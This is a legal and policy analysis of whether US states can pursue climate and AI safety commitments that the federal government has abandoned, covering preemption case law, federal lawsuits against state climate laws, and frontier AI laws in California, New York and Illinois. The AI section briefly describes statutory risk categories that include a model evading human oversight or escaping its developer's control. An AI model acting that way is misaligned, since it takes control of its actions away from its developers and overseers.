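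The Supreme Court found, five to four, that the state's approach clearly conflicted with the president's. The majority wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves." Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the agreements did not mention state disclosure laws. Spiegel explains in *Foreign Affairs Federalism* that Ginsburg thought the majority had inferred a policy against such laws from agreements that committed the government only to advising courts.

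*Garamendi* is the best precedent for a president who wants to override a state law without going to Congress. But the policy in that case was part of a bargain with another country, and federal officials had written to California's leaders to object to the state law. A president who only leaves an agreement has not made a new bargain that state law could disrupt.

### Intrusion on a federal field

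The US Supreme Court's *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) is the leading case on field preemption. An Oregon resident died in 1962 without a will, and his heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country let Americans inherit there on the same terms, their country let Americans receive the inherited money in the United States, and the foreign heirs could keep what they received from Oregon without confiscation. If the heirs didn't meet these conditions and no one else was eligible, the state took the property.

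To apply these conditions, state judges had to assess how foreign governments treated their own citizens, and some did so with enthusiasm. In a case about sending money to Hungary, one judge quoted by Murthy called himself "a bigoted anti-Communist." The Supreme Court struck down Oregon's conditions as an intrusion into foreign affairs, even though states traditionally govern inheritance and the Justice Department had told the justices that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the result, wrote that a state law's validity should not depend on "the shifting winds at the State Department."

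The Supreme Court has rarely returned to the idea. When Vázquez wrote *W(h)ither Zschernig?* (2001), *Zschernig* was still the only case in which the justices had struck down a state law on this ground. In a footnote in *Garamendi*, the majority tried to reconcile the two forms of preemption. It suggested that a court may not need to find a conflict if a state takes a position on foreign policy with no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility. If the state is acting within its traditional responsibilities, it makes sense to require a conflict, and to weigh the strength of the state's interest when deciding how serious the conflict must be.

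The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, turned that footnote into a two-part test. Under this test, a state law falls without any conflict only if two things are true:

- The law has no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility.
- It intrudes on the federal government's power over foreign affairs, with more than an incidental or indirect effect.

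The court used the test in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012). California had let victims of the Armenian Genocide and their heirs sue in its courts over unpaid insurance policies. States normally regulate insurance, but the judges looked for the law's "real purpose" in its text and legislative history. They concluded that California wanted to provide a forum for victims of particular foreign events and to send a political message. To decide who qualified, state judges would have had to investigate what happened in the Ottoman Empire. The federal government had long avoided taking a position on the genocide so as not to offend Turkey, an ally. The Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view, was told that the law did intrude, and declined to hear the case.

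The Ninth Circuit later limited the test. In 2016, it let Glendale, California, keep a monument to the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. Japan's government had protested the monument. Cammack (2018), in *California, Climate, and Dormant Foreign Affairs Preemption (Again)*, stresses the court's point that the monument did not change anyone's legal rights or duties. Governors who sign nonbinding climate declarations can defend them on the same ground.

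No other circuit has expressly adopted the two-part test, according to Cammack, though some weigh similar factors. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a Florida policy restricting academic travel to countries that sponsor terrorism. It reasoned that the state had a strong interest in managing its own spending and universities, and that no express federal policy conflicted with the restriction.

### A limit on what presidents can do alone

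*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) was almost the reverse of the climate dispute, because the president was trying to make a state honor an international commitment. Texas authorities had not told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom the state later sentenced to death, that he could ask his consulate for help. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and others like it. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, and Texas refused.

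The Supreme Court sided with Texas. The United States had ratified the relevant treaties, but they did not make the international court's judgments binding on American courts without a further act of Congress. The president could not substitute his own order for that act.

Some scholars think this leaves little of *Garamendi*. Cammack quotes Mark Weisburd, a law professor, who found it "impossible" to see *Garamendi*'s broad standard surviving. The justices in *Medellín* described *Garamendi* as a case about settling international claims, which presidents have long done by executive agreement. Climate policy has no such history. However, the justices did not overrule *Garamendi*, and lower courts still apply it.

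A later case also supports presidential power. Murthy notes in *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec* that in 2015 the Supreme Court gave the president sole power to recognize foreign governments because the nation must speak with one voice on that subject. But the justices added that the president does not determine all foreign policy alone. *Medellín* makes it harder for a president to turn a foreign policy preference into a rule for states, but it does not settle whether a state may work against that preference.

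### Can leaving an agreement override state law?

None of the leading cases involved withdrawal from an international agreement. When the president withdraws from one, he may be making a policy that states must respect, or he may only be ending a federal commitment without changing what states are allowed to do.

Cammack makes the best argument that withdrawal can preempt state law. In domestic cases, the Supreme Court has accepted that a federal decision not to regulate can amount to a judgment that nobody should, and that such a decision would displace state law as fully as a regulation. Courts also treat an agency's repeal of a rule as a deliberate act and review it as closely as the adoption of one. She reasons that if joining an international agreement can displace state law, leaving one should be able to as well. In *Movsesian*, the federal government's careful silence was enough to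 defeat a California law, and leaving the Paris Agreement was a much clearer act than that silence.

Under what lawyers call the bargaining-chip theory, the president's policy after leaving a climate agreement might be to make no climate promises until the country gets better terms. A state that cuts its emissions anyway gives away cuts the president hoped to trade for those terms.

The case against preemption is that withdrawal ends only a national obligation to other countries. California's carbon market was running before the United States joined Paris, and no court had found that it conflicted with foreign policy. It is hard to see why leaving Paris would make the same program unlawful. Leaving can hardly forbid California to cut its emissions when membership did not require Texas to cut any. Cammack's comparison shows that a withdrawal could express a policy against state action, but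 a court would still have to identify a source for that policy.

In 2017 it was difficult to tell what the federal government's foreign policy on climate was. Trump called the Paris Agreement unfair and said he might renegotiate it. Cammack thought his real policy might be to put economic growth ahead of climate measures, which could threaten state laws that impose costs on companies. But the White House also said it supported states and cities making their own choices on climate policy "within their respective borders." If that was the policy, California's emissions rules were consistent with it.

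Murthy adds that a president acting without Congress would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, which do not plausibly include environmental regulation. Congress has let states adopt stricter air-pollution rules than the federal ones, with some exceptions, mainly for vehicles. In its 2019 lawsuit over the Quebec link, the Trump administration described emissions trading as "interwoven" with economic growth and national security, a field in which judges usually defer to presidents. Murthy objects that the same reasoning would put building codes, zoning and bus routes under presidential control.

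Courts had already heard the bargaining-chip theory after Bush declined in 2001 to implement the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement. He objected that it set emissions limits for rich countries but not for developing ones such as China. California responded with a 2002 law to limit greenhouse gases from cars. Opponents argued that state cuts would weaken the president's bargaining position in seeking a deal that also bound developing countries. In 2006 a federal district court in California allowed that claim to proceed.

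The next year, after the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, the court reversed itself and held that a plan to negotiate is a strategy and not yet a policy. It also doubted that the strategy made sense, comparing it to pouring poison into a shared well until the other side agrees to stop. A federal court in Vermont rejected a similar challenge the same year.

Bush had a better case than Trump in one respect. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries, so Bush could name the terms he wanted. Murthy argues that the theory fits the Paris Agreement poorly because Trump could have weakened the American target without leaving.

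The case against preemption is stronger when the president only withdraws. It would weaken if he followed the withdrawal with a new agreement that placed demands on the states, or if Congress passed a law. Until February 2027, when the United States is due to leave the UN climate convention, California can also argue that its policies advance the goals of a treaty the Senate approved.

### The July 2020 ruling on California's carbon market

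Only the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California has decided whether federal withdrawal from the Paris Agreement overrode a state climate program. Judge William Shubb ruled for California twice, rejecting the treaty and compact claims in March and the foreign-affairs preemption claim in July.

The administration said the program conflicted with three federal policies. The first was the Global Climate Protection Act of 1987, in which Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to propose a national climate policy and the State Department to work on the problem through diplomacy. The administration compared the act with the Burma sanctions, but Shubb found that it contained little beyond general goals and a duty to report to Congress, and that it gave the president no control over emissions for California to interfere with.

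The second was the UN climate convention. Shubb held that the carbon market was consistent with it, because the convention aims to stabilize greenhouse gases and calls for doing so at the lowest possible cost.

The third was the withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The administration argued that the link helped Canada take part in an agreement the president had rejected, because Article 6 lets one country count emissions cuts made in another toward its own target. But only parties to the agreement can authorize such transfers, and neither California nor Quebec is a party. The withdrawal also weakened the administration's argument, because the United States would not be able to authorize transfers either once it left.

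The administration also said that the link undermined the president's effort to negotiate a better deal. Shubb replied that to be overridden, a state law must conflict with a definite policy, such as one set out in a treaty, a statute or an express statement by the executive branch. He cited the 2007 California ruling on car emissions, which distinguished a policy from the means of negotiating one. The administration could not point to a new climate agreement, or even one in development.

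Field preemption was a closer question, and California lost on the first of its two parts, whether the state was acting within a traditional state responsibility. Shubb accepted that a state may regulate pollution and that the link lowered costs for local businesses. But the legislature had directed regulators to help develop international programs for cutting greenhouse gases, and had declared that it hoped to encourage other countries to act. Shubb found that California had gone beyond its traditional role by creating an international carbon market for that purpose. He suggested that a market confined to American states would probably not have had this problem.

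The judge reached this conclusion from the text of the law and its regulations. The administration had quoted California's governors at length, but he refused to consider their speeches, which he had earlier dismissed as political hyperbole. Another judge might count such speeches against California, especially since courts in the Ninth Circuit have to look for a law's real purpose.

The administration still had to show that the program intruded on federal power, and it again relied on *Crosby*. Shubb found three differences between the two cases.

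| | Massachusetts and Burma | California and Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| President's authority | Congress had given him broad power over sanctions | Congress had given him no comparable power |
| Reach of the state measure | State purchasing boycott aimed at an entire country | Cooperation with one Canadian province |
| Evidence of harm | Allies protested, Japan and the European Union filed trade complaints, and federal officials consistently objected | No evidence that the program had affected any negotiation |

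Shubb thought the lack of evidence mattered most. He called it "a distinct possibility" that other countries would choose to negotiate with California instead of Washington, but the administration had not shown that this had happened or would happen. Its concern was also new, since in 2014 the federal government had described the carbon market as complementary to its own policies. The administration's claim failed because it had proved only one of the two parts of the test.

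This gave California less protection than the result suggests. A future administration could gather the evidence missing in 2020, such as a formal protest from another country or a negotiation that stalled because of a state program. The state would also start with a finding against it on traditional state responsibility. A higher court might well reject that finding, since Shubb's own March ruling had treated control of air pollution as a long-standing state power. The two rulings answered different legal questions, but they are hard to reconcile completely.

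The administration filed a notice of appeal on September 14, 2020, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*. The appeal ended in 2021, after Biden took office, without a ruling on the merits. Shubb's decision, like his March ruling, therefore binds no other judge. The Ninth Circuit's test still binds judges in California but not those in New York, and the Supreme Court could replace it.

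### State burdens on foreign commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade with other countries. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against foreign commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The Supreme Court developed its main test in tax cases. A state tax can fail if it raises the risk that two governments will tax the same thing, or if it keeps the country from speaking with one voice on foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the justices struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers that Japan already taxed. The tax also conflicted with a treaty the United States had joined.

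The Trump administration included a foreign commerce claim in its 2019 lawsuit but dropped it in April 2020, saying it largely duplicated the foreign-affairs claim. Murthy doubted that it could have succeeded, because the carbon market is not a tax and creates no obvious risk of double taxation. States have more reason to worry about foreign commerce claims if they charge foreign companies extra or treat foreign goods worse than local ones. The Ninth Circuit has upheld California's fuel standards, which hold suppliers inside and outside the state to the same environmental rules.

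### What makes a state law more or less vulnerable?

Four features matter most:

- **Stated purpose:** A law is safer if the legislature explains how it protects the state's own residents than if it sets out to change what other countries do. Hawaii's 2017 climate law criticized the withdrawal from Paris, and Cammack thought this could expose it to challenge even though it spent only about $100,000.
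- **Targeting of a foreign country:** Risk rises when a law singles out one country, especially if that country protests. Murthy gives the example of a state refusing to buy Indian goods because India burns too much coal. In 1986 the Justice Department concluded that states could sell their investments in companies tied to apartheid South Africa, but *Crosby* and *Garamendi* have since made that less certain.
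- **A traditional state subject:** Pollution, land use, insurance and inheritance are all familiar state subjects, but the label alone did not save Oregon's inheritance law or California's insurance laws. A general rule is safer. The Ninth Circuit struck down a California law on lawsuits over art stolen during the Holocaust, then upheld a broader time limit for recovering stolen art.
- **A specific federal policy:** A statute, treaty or executive agreement on the same point is the greatest danger, while a president's hope for a better deal is probably not enough. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, California reduced this risk by ending state contracts only with people and companies already under federal sanctions.

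## How has Washington attacked state climate policy since 2025?

Since Trump returned to office, the federal government has fought state climate policy in two main ways. The Justice Department has sued states, arguing their laws are invalid, and Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have tried to revoke powers that states hold only because a federal law grants them. The lawsuits have blocked one New York law but have otherwise achieved little so far. Revoking federal permission ended California's plan to phase out new gasoline cars and the same plan in the states that had copied it.

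### The April 2025 order

On April 8, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Protecting American Energy From State Overreach* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to identify state and local laws that burden domestic energy and might be unconstitutional or otherwise unenforceable, starting with laws on subjects such as climate change, carbon emissions and carbon taxes. It also directed her to act against any she judged illegal.

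In his order, Trump accused New York and Vermont of extorting energy companies by charging them for past emissions, and California of imposing "impossible caps" through its carbon market. He also objected to states that sue energy companies over climate damage. The order does not mention Quebec or the Paris Agreement.

An executive order like this cannot void a state law. It only instructs federal officials, and the Supremacy Clause does not place such instructions above state law. The attorney general could act only against laws she thought illegal for some other reason, and she had to persuade a judge. Trump also asked her to recommend legislation, which suggests he expected that lawsuits might not be enough.

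### What the lawsuits achieved

Within a month the Justice Department had sued Hawaii, Michigan, New York and Vermont, and it later sued California over limits on oil drilling. Jones Day's *The Trump Administration's Actions Against State Climate Laws and Lawsuits* (2025) covers the first four cases.

| State | What the department wanted to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | A planned lawsuit against fossil fuel companies | Dismissed in April 2026 |
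| Michigan | A planned lawsuit against fossil fuel companies | Dismissed |
| New York | A law charging fossil fuel companies for past emissions | Federal government won in September 2026 |
| Vermont | A similar law | Argued in March 2026, still undecided in late September |
| California | A ban on new oil and gas wells within 3,200 feet of homes, schools and similar places | Judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 |

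Hawaii sued the companies one day after the federal government sued to prevent it. A federal judge dismissed the government's case for lack of standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the court could remedy. Barry and Tigre (2026), in *Climate Litigation Updates (April 30, 2026)*, explain that the government's theory depended on guesses about how others would react to a lawsuit not yet filed. The government had also guessed wrong about the claims Hawaii would make. In Michigan, another judge found the alleged harms too speculative, and the state went ahead with its suit, according to World Without Genocide's *Update on Climate Legislation and Litigation* (2026).

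The federal government did much better against New York, where it could challenge a law the state had already passed. The law, known as a climate superfund, would have collected $75 billion over 25 years from companies that extract or refine fossil fuels to pay for projects to adapt to climate change. Each company's bill would have depended on its share of greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 through 2024. The state had until June 30, 2028, to send the bills.

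West Virginia led 22 states, joined by business groups, in one challenge to New York's law, and the federal government brought its own. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*, the government argued that the Clean Air Act and federal power over foreign affairs both overrode the law, and that New York was regulating beyond its borders and burdening interstate and foreign commerce.

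West Virginia's side won first, on August 31, 2026. Chief Judge Brenda Sannes relied on a 2021 decision in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected New York City's suit against Chevron and other oil companies. According to Holland & Knight (2026), she found that the superfund law imposed much the same liability as the city had sought, and that the Clean Air Act did not let New York impose it for emissions from other states. In the federal government's case, New York State (2026) argued that the 2021 decision did not address whether the Clean Air Act overrides a state statute.

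Judge Sannes held that New York could not charge foreign companies for emissions in other countries because doing so would intrude on federal authority over foreign affairs, according to Hodgson Russ' *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted*. She needed this separate ground because the Clean Air Act does not cover those emissions.

On September 23 Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government on the same two grounds and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. He accepted that the federal government had standing because of its sovereign interests in regulating greenhouse gases and conducting foreign affairs (Jones 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). He did not decide the claims about commerce or regulation beyond the state's borders. New York had hired Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, who concluded that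 the federal government had misrepresented international law.

New York judges accepted the foreign-affairs argument that had failed in the 2020 challenge to California's carbon market. Their rulings probably do not threaten that market directly, because New York was billing companies for emissions around the world, while California limits emissions connected to its own economy. The rulings do not bind courts in California, and higher courts may still reverse them.

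The New York litigation also raised whether federal withdrawal leaves states more room to act. The Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of the business groups, argued that the US withdrawal from the UN climate convention did not weaken its case, because the limit on state power comes from the Constitution. If that is right, a state gains no authority over foreign affairs when the president abandons a treaty.

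Vermont has little reason for optimism, since the same 2021 appeals decision binds its federal court. But the lawsuits did not immediately discourage other states. E&E News' *5 climate court battles to watch in 2026* reported that New Jersey lawmakers planned to discuss a superfund bill and that Maryland was investigating the idea. New York has since lost twice, which may make such laws less attractive.

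### The carbon markets have survived

Trump named California's carbon market in his order, but the Justice Department does not appear to have renewed its challenge to the market's link with Quebec's. It would have to overcome two 2020 rulings against it, and a new suit would go to courts in the Ninth Circuit, where precedent has not become more favorable to it since.

A private company, PacifiCorp, has also challenged Washington State's climate rules. The state gives away emissions allowances for electricity sold to Washington's utility customers, but PacifiCorp's gas-fired plant there must buy them for electricity it sends to other states. The company called this unconstitutional discrimination, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim by two votes to one in August 2026, as Barry and Tigre (2026) report in *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)*. The majority reasoned that in-state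 and out-of-state customers were not comparable because Washington already imposes separate clean-energy requirements on electricity for its own customers.

### Canceling California's vehicle waivers

California's authority over cars is much weaker than its authority over factories and power plants. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. California can do so only if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states can then adopt identical standards. Rules in many states therefore depend on one federal waiver.

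Congress canceled three of these waivers in 2025 using the Congressional Review Act, which lets it repeal recent federal regulations with a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes required for most legislation. The EPA had sent Congress the waivers as if they were regulations, and Toyota, General Motors and other automakers had lobbied for relief. Trump signed the three resolutions in June.

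The best-known waiver let California end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Another let it require manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks, and the third let it set stricter limits on smog-forming pollution from heavy trucks. Eleven other states had adopted the car rule. Although the resolutions did not name them, these states also lost the power to enforce it, and they cannot replace it with their own emission standards. They can still subsidize electric cars, build chargers and buy clean vehicles for public fleets, but these measures cost the states money, whereas the rule put the obligation on manufacturers.

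This hurt the states in transportation, where they had the most to show for their efforts.

California and other states are suing to restore the three waivers, which remain cancelled while the case proceeds. More than a year after the resolutions, the case was still at an early stage. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit was deciding which trade groups could join it, according to Barry and Tigre.

The EPA tried the same method again in June 2026, sending Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009, for cars, trucks and lawn and garden equipment. California sued before Congress could vote, and on September 2 Judge Beryl Howell blocked the attempt in a preliminary ruling. The Congressional Review Act generally lets Congress cancel an agency's rules but not its orders, which decide particular cases (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*).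 The EPA had treated waivers as orders for decades. Howell wrote that the agency could not call waivers rules when dealing with Congress and ignore the consequences, and she told it to restore the earlier situation as far as it could (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

Howell's reasoning also casts doubt on the 2025 cancellation, but the cancellation will be harder to undo. She stopped an agency before Congress had voted. In the older case, California is asking a court to set aside resolutions that Congress passed and the president signed, and courts rarely question the procedures Congress used to pass a law.

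The administration appealed Howell's ruling on September 15. On November 4, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn it (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). Republicans have little time, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are unlikely to hold the vote. If the four waivers last until then, they will probably be safe from a congressional vote for at least two years.

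Washington can also withdraw federal grants. In October 2025 the Energy Department canceled more than 300 grants after a White House official announced nearly $8 billion in cuts to climate funding. A judge ruled in January 2026 that ending grants because the recipients were in "Blue States" violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the department reinstated the plaintiffs' grants. Canceling grants can delay a state's projects even when the state or its cities win in court, since they may wait months for the money.

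### Does repealing the endangerment finding help the states?

The EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding in February 2026 removed federal limits on greenhouse gases from new vehicles but did not cancel any state law. It also gave states a new argument. They say that if the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no power over these gases, it can hardly prevent states from dealing with them. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School expected the repeal to play "a prominent role" in the states' defense, according to e-mc2.gr's *How Trump's EPA rollbacks give US states new tools in climate suits*.

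New York State (2026) used this argument to defend its superfund law. The Chamber of Commerce replied that the repeal did not change the Constitution, the scope of the Clean Air Act or earlier court decisions. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) reports that Sannes still held that the Clean Air Act overrode New York's law.

The states' argument is stronger against the claim that the Clean Air Act blocks their laws than against the broader claim that pollution crossing state borders is a federal matter whatever the EPA does. It probably does little to help California regulate cars, because the Act expressly bars state standards for new vehicles. Environmental and health groups have sued to restore the finding. If they succeed, the EPA will regain a basis for regulating greenhouse gases, but the states will lose this argument.

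### What *Suncor* could change

The Supreme Court may soon decide how far states can go in making companies pay for climate damage. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor Energy and Exxon Mobil under state law, and Colorado's highest court let the case proceed. The justices agreed in February 2026 to review that decision and heard arguments on October 5. The Trump administration urged them to end the suit (Thakore and Kim 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court*). A ruling should come by early July 2027. More than two dozen similar cases could depend on it (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

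State courts have disagreed about these claims. In March 2026 Maryland's highest court dismissed suits in which Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County accused oil companies of misleading the public. The majority thought the local governments were really trying to regulate emissions worldwide, which only federal law could do. Two dissenting justices said the majority had relied on the companies' description of the case instead of the claims the local governments had brought. Minnesota's courts have let that state's deception claims continue.

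A broad win for the companies would probably end most such lawsuits and make it much harder for New York to save its superfund law. A win for Boulder would weaken the 2021 appeals decision behind New York's defeats, though New York would still have to answer the foreign-affairs rulings. The justices could also decide that they lack jurisdiction, which would leave the main question undecided. A Hawaii court refused to pause that state's case partly because of this possibility, while a California court paused the suits by California and its local governments.

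Even a broad ruling for the companies would not necessarily threaten the policies that matter most to the states' emissions targets. Boulder wants damages for harm from global emissions, while a clean-electricity standard or a carbon market regulates activity connected to the state. These policies would be at greater risk if the justices' reasoning also covered state limits on local emissions.

### Which tools changed state policy?

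The 2025 resolutions had the largest effect, ending enforceable vehicle rules in a dozen states that have not been able to restore them. The Justice Department's suit against New York blocked a major law before the state collected any money, although West Virginia's coalition had already won a similar ruling. The suits against Hawaii and Michigan did not change policy, and the executive order affected the states legally only through the cases that followed it.

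The administration has had much less success against policies that rest on a state's own authority over its power plants, buildings and industry. Congress could override those policies too, but only by passing an ordinary law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. California's car rules were easier to cancel because they depended on federal waivers, and Republicans in Congress found a way to revoke three of those waivers with a simple majority.

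## Which international AI safety commitments could a state carry out?

State laws on AI safety, like California's carbon market, do not need federal permission, and three states have passed such laws since September 2025. Whether these laws could sustain an international commitment depends first on what countries and companies have promised.

Governments have agreed to cooperate on AI safety, but no country has set itself a measurable goal, like the national targets under the Paris Agreement, that a state could copy. The most specific promises come from companies, and a state can turn those into legal duties.

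| Commitment | Who made it | US government's position | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed under Biden, not renounced | Pursue the same aims |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, 2024 | National governments and the EU | Signed under Biden, not renounced | Pursue the same aims |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Not a party | Require the same conduct |
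| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | National governments and the EU | Signed but not ratified | Apply its principles to state agencies |
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Still a member | Help with technical work indirectly |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Dozens of countries | Declined | Pursue the same aims |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Companies offering AI models in the EU | Not a party | Require the same conduct |
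| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Dozens of countries | Signed | Pursue the same aims |

### What has the United States left?

The United States has not formally left any of these commitments. It declined one, never ratified another, and has lost interest in some of the rest.

At a British summit in November 2023, governments including the United States and China agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to work together to understand the risks of the most advanced models. In May 2024 the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation on AI, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

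Ministers at Seoul went a little further. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities pose severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They wanted proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the statement from that summit set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. A year later in New Delhi, the Trump administration signed a broad, voluntary declaration while rejecting global AI governance.

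These declarations create no legal duties and have no exit procedure, so a president can ignore them without withdrawing. The summits' subject has also changed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, notes that the first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the one in Paris the AI Action Summit and the one in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit.

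The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty on the list. It requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It mainly covers how public authorities use AI, not how companies test their most powerful models. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it, so the treaty's main duties do not bind the country.

The clearest commitment Washington has kept is membership in the network of government AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024. The network has since replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain now coordinates it, according to the UK government. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science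 Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the network's recommended practices for automated tests of AI models. The center also has agreements to test new models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

### Where a state can take part

A state cannot join the convention, and the summit declarations were agreements among national governments. A state could still apply the convention's principles to its own agencies, for instance by checking whether software that decides on public benefits discriminates. That would affect how the state treats its residents but do little about the risks of the most advanced models.

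A state also cannot join the institutes' network the way California joined the World Health Organization's outbreak network. All ten members of the AI network are government bodies representing a country or the EU.

A state could participate indirectly by joining the NIST AI Consortium, which develops guidelines and standards for measuring AI. Its more than 280 members have included state and local governments as well as companies and nonprofits, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. One of its groups works on chemical and biological security. But this option depends on the federal government. NIST has already dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and widened its focus to innovation and adoption, and a state that joined would have no say in whether the agency ended the work or left the international network.

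California could also support research within the state. SB 53, its AI safety law, calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably be housed at the University of California. Academics there could use it to study and test models. The plan is due by January 2027, but only if lawmakers fund the work, and the law does not require anyone to build the cluster.

### What the companies promised

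Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. The original signers include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and set out what the company would do if a model crossed one. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies also promised to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their "home governments".

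The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. OpenAI's home government is therefore the US federal government, not California's, although California could still ask to be one of the trusted bodies. They also call for risk thresholds that align with international agreements to which the home government is a party. If the United States left such an agreement, American companies would no longer be committed to aligning their thresholds with it, even though they had not withdrawn from anything themselves.

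Companies have kept these promises unevenly. CSIS cites one tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for following the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. The summit created no fines for companies that break the commitments, but a state law could.

The EU code of practice is also voluntary, but it details how developers can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

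### Three state laws on frontier AI

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. According to Kohler's *Technology Federalism* (2025), he said in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first law of its kind in the nation.

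New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and approved in final form on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws cover almost the same companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before. Using outside estimates, CSIS found only three models above the threshold in May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use and the laws also count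 the computing used to refine a model after its first training run.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

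Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside experts, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. A company that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

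| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
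| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The details come from the laws: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but these penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

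The companies that face these penalties each have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and some have many billions, so a $1 million fine is small for them. Public embarrassment may deter them more, and so may the risk that a published violation would help someone suing them.

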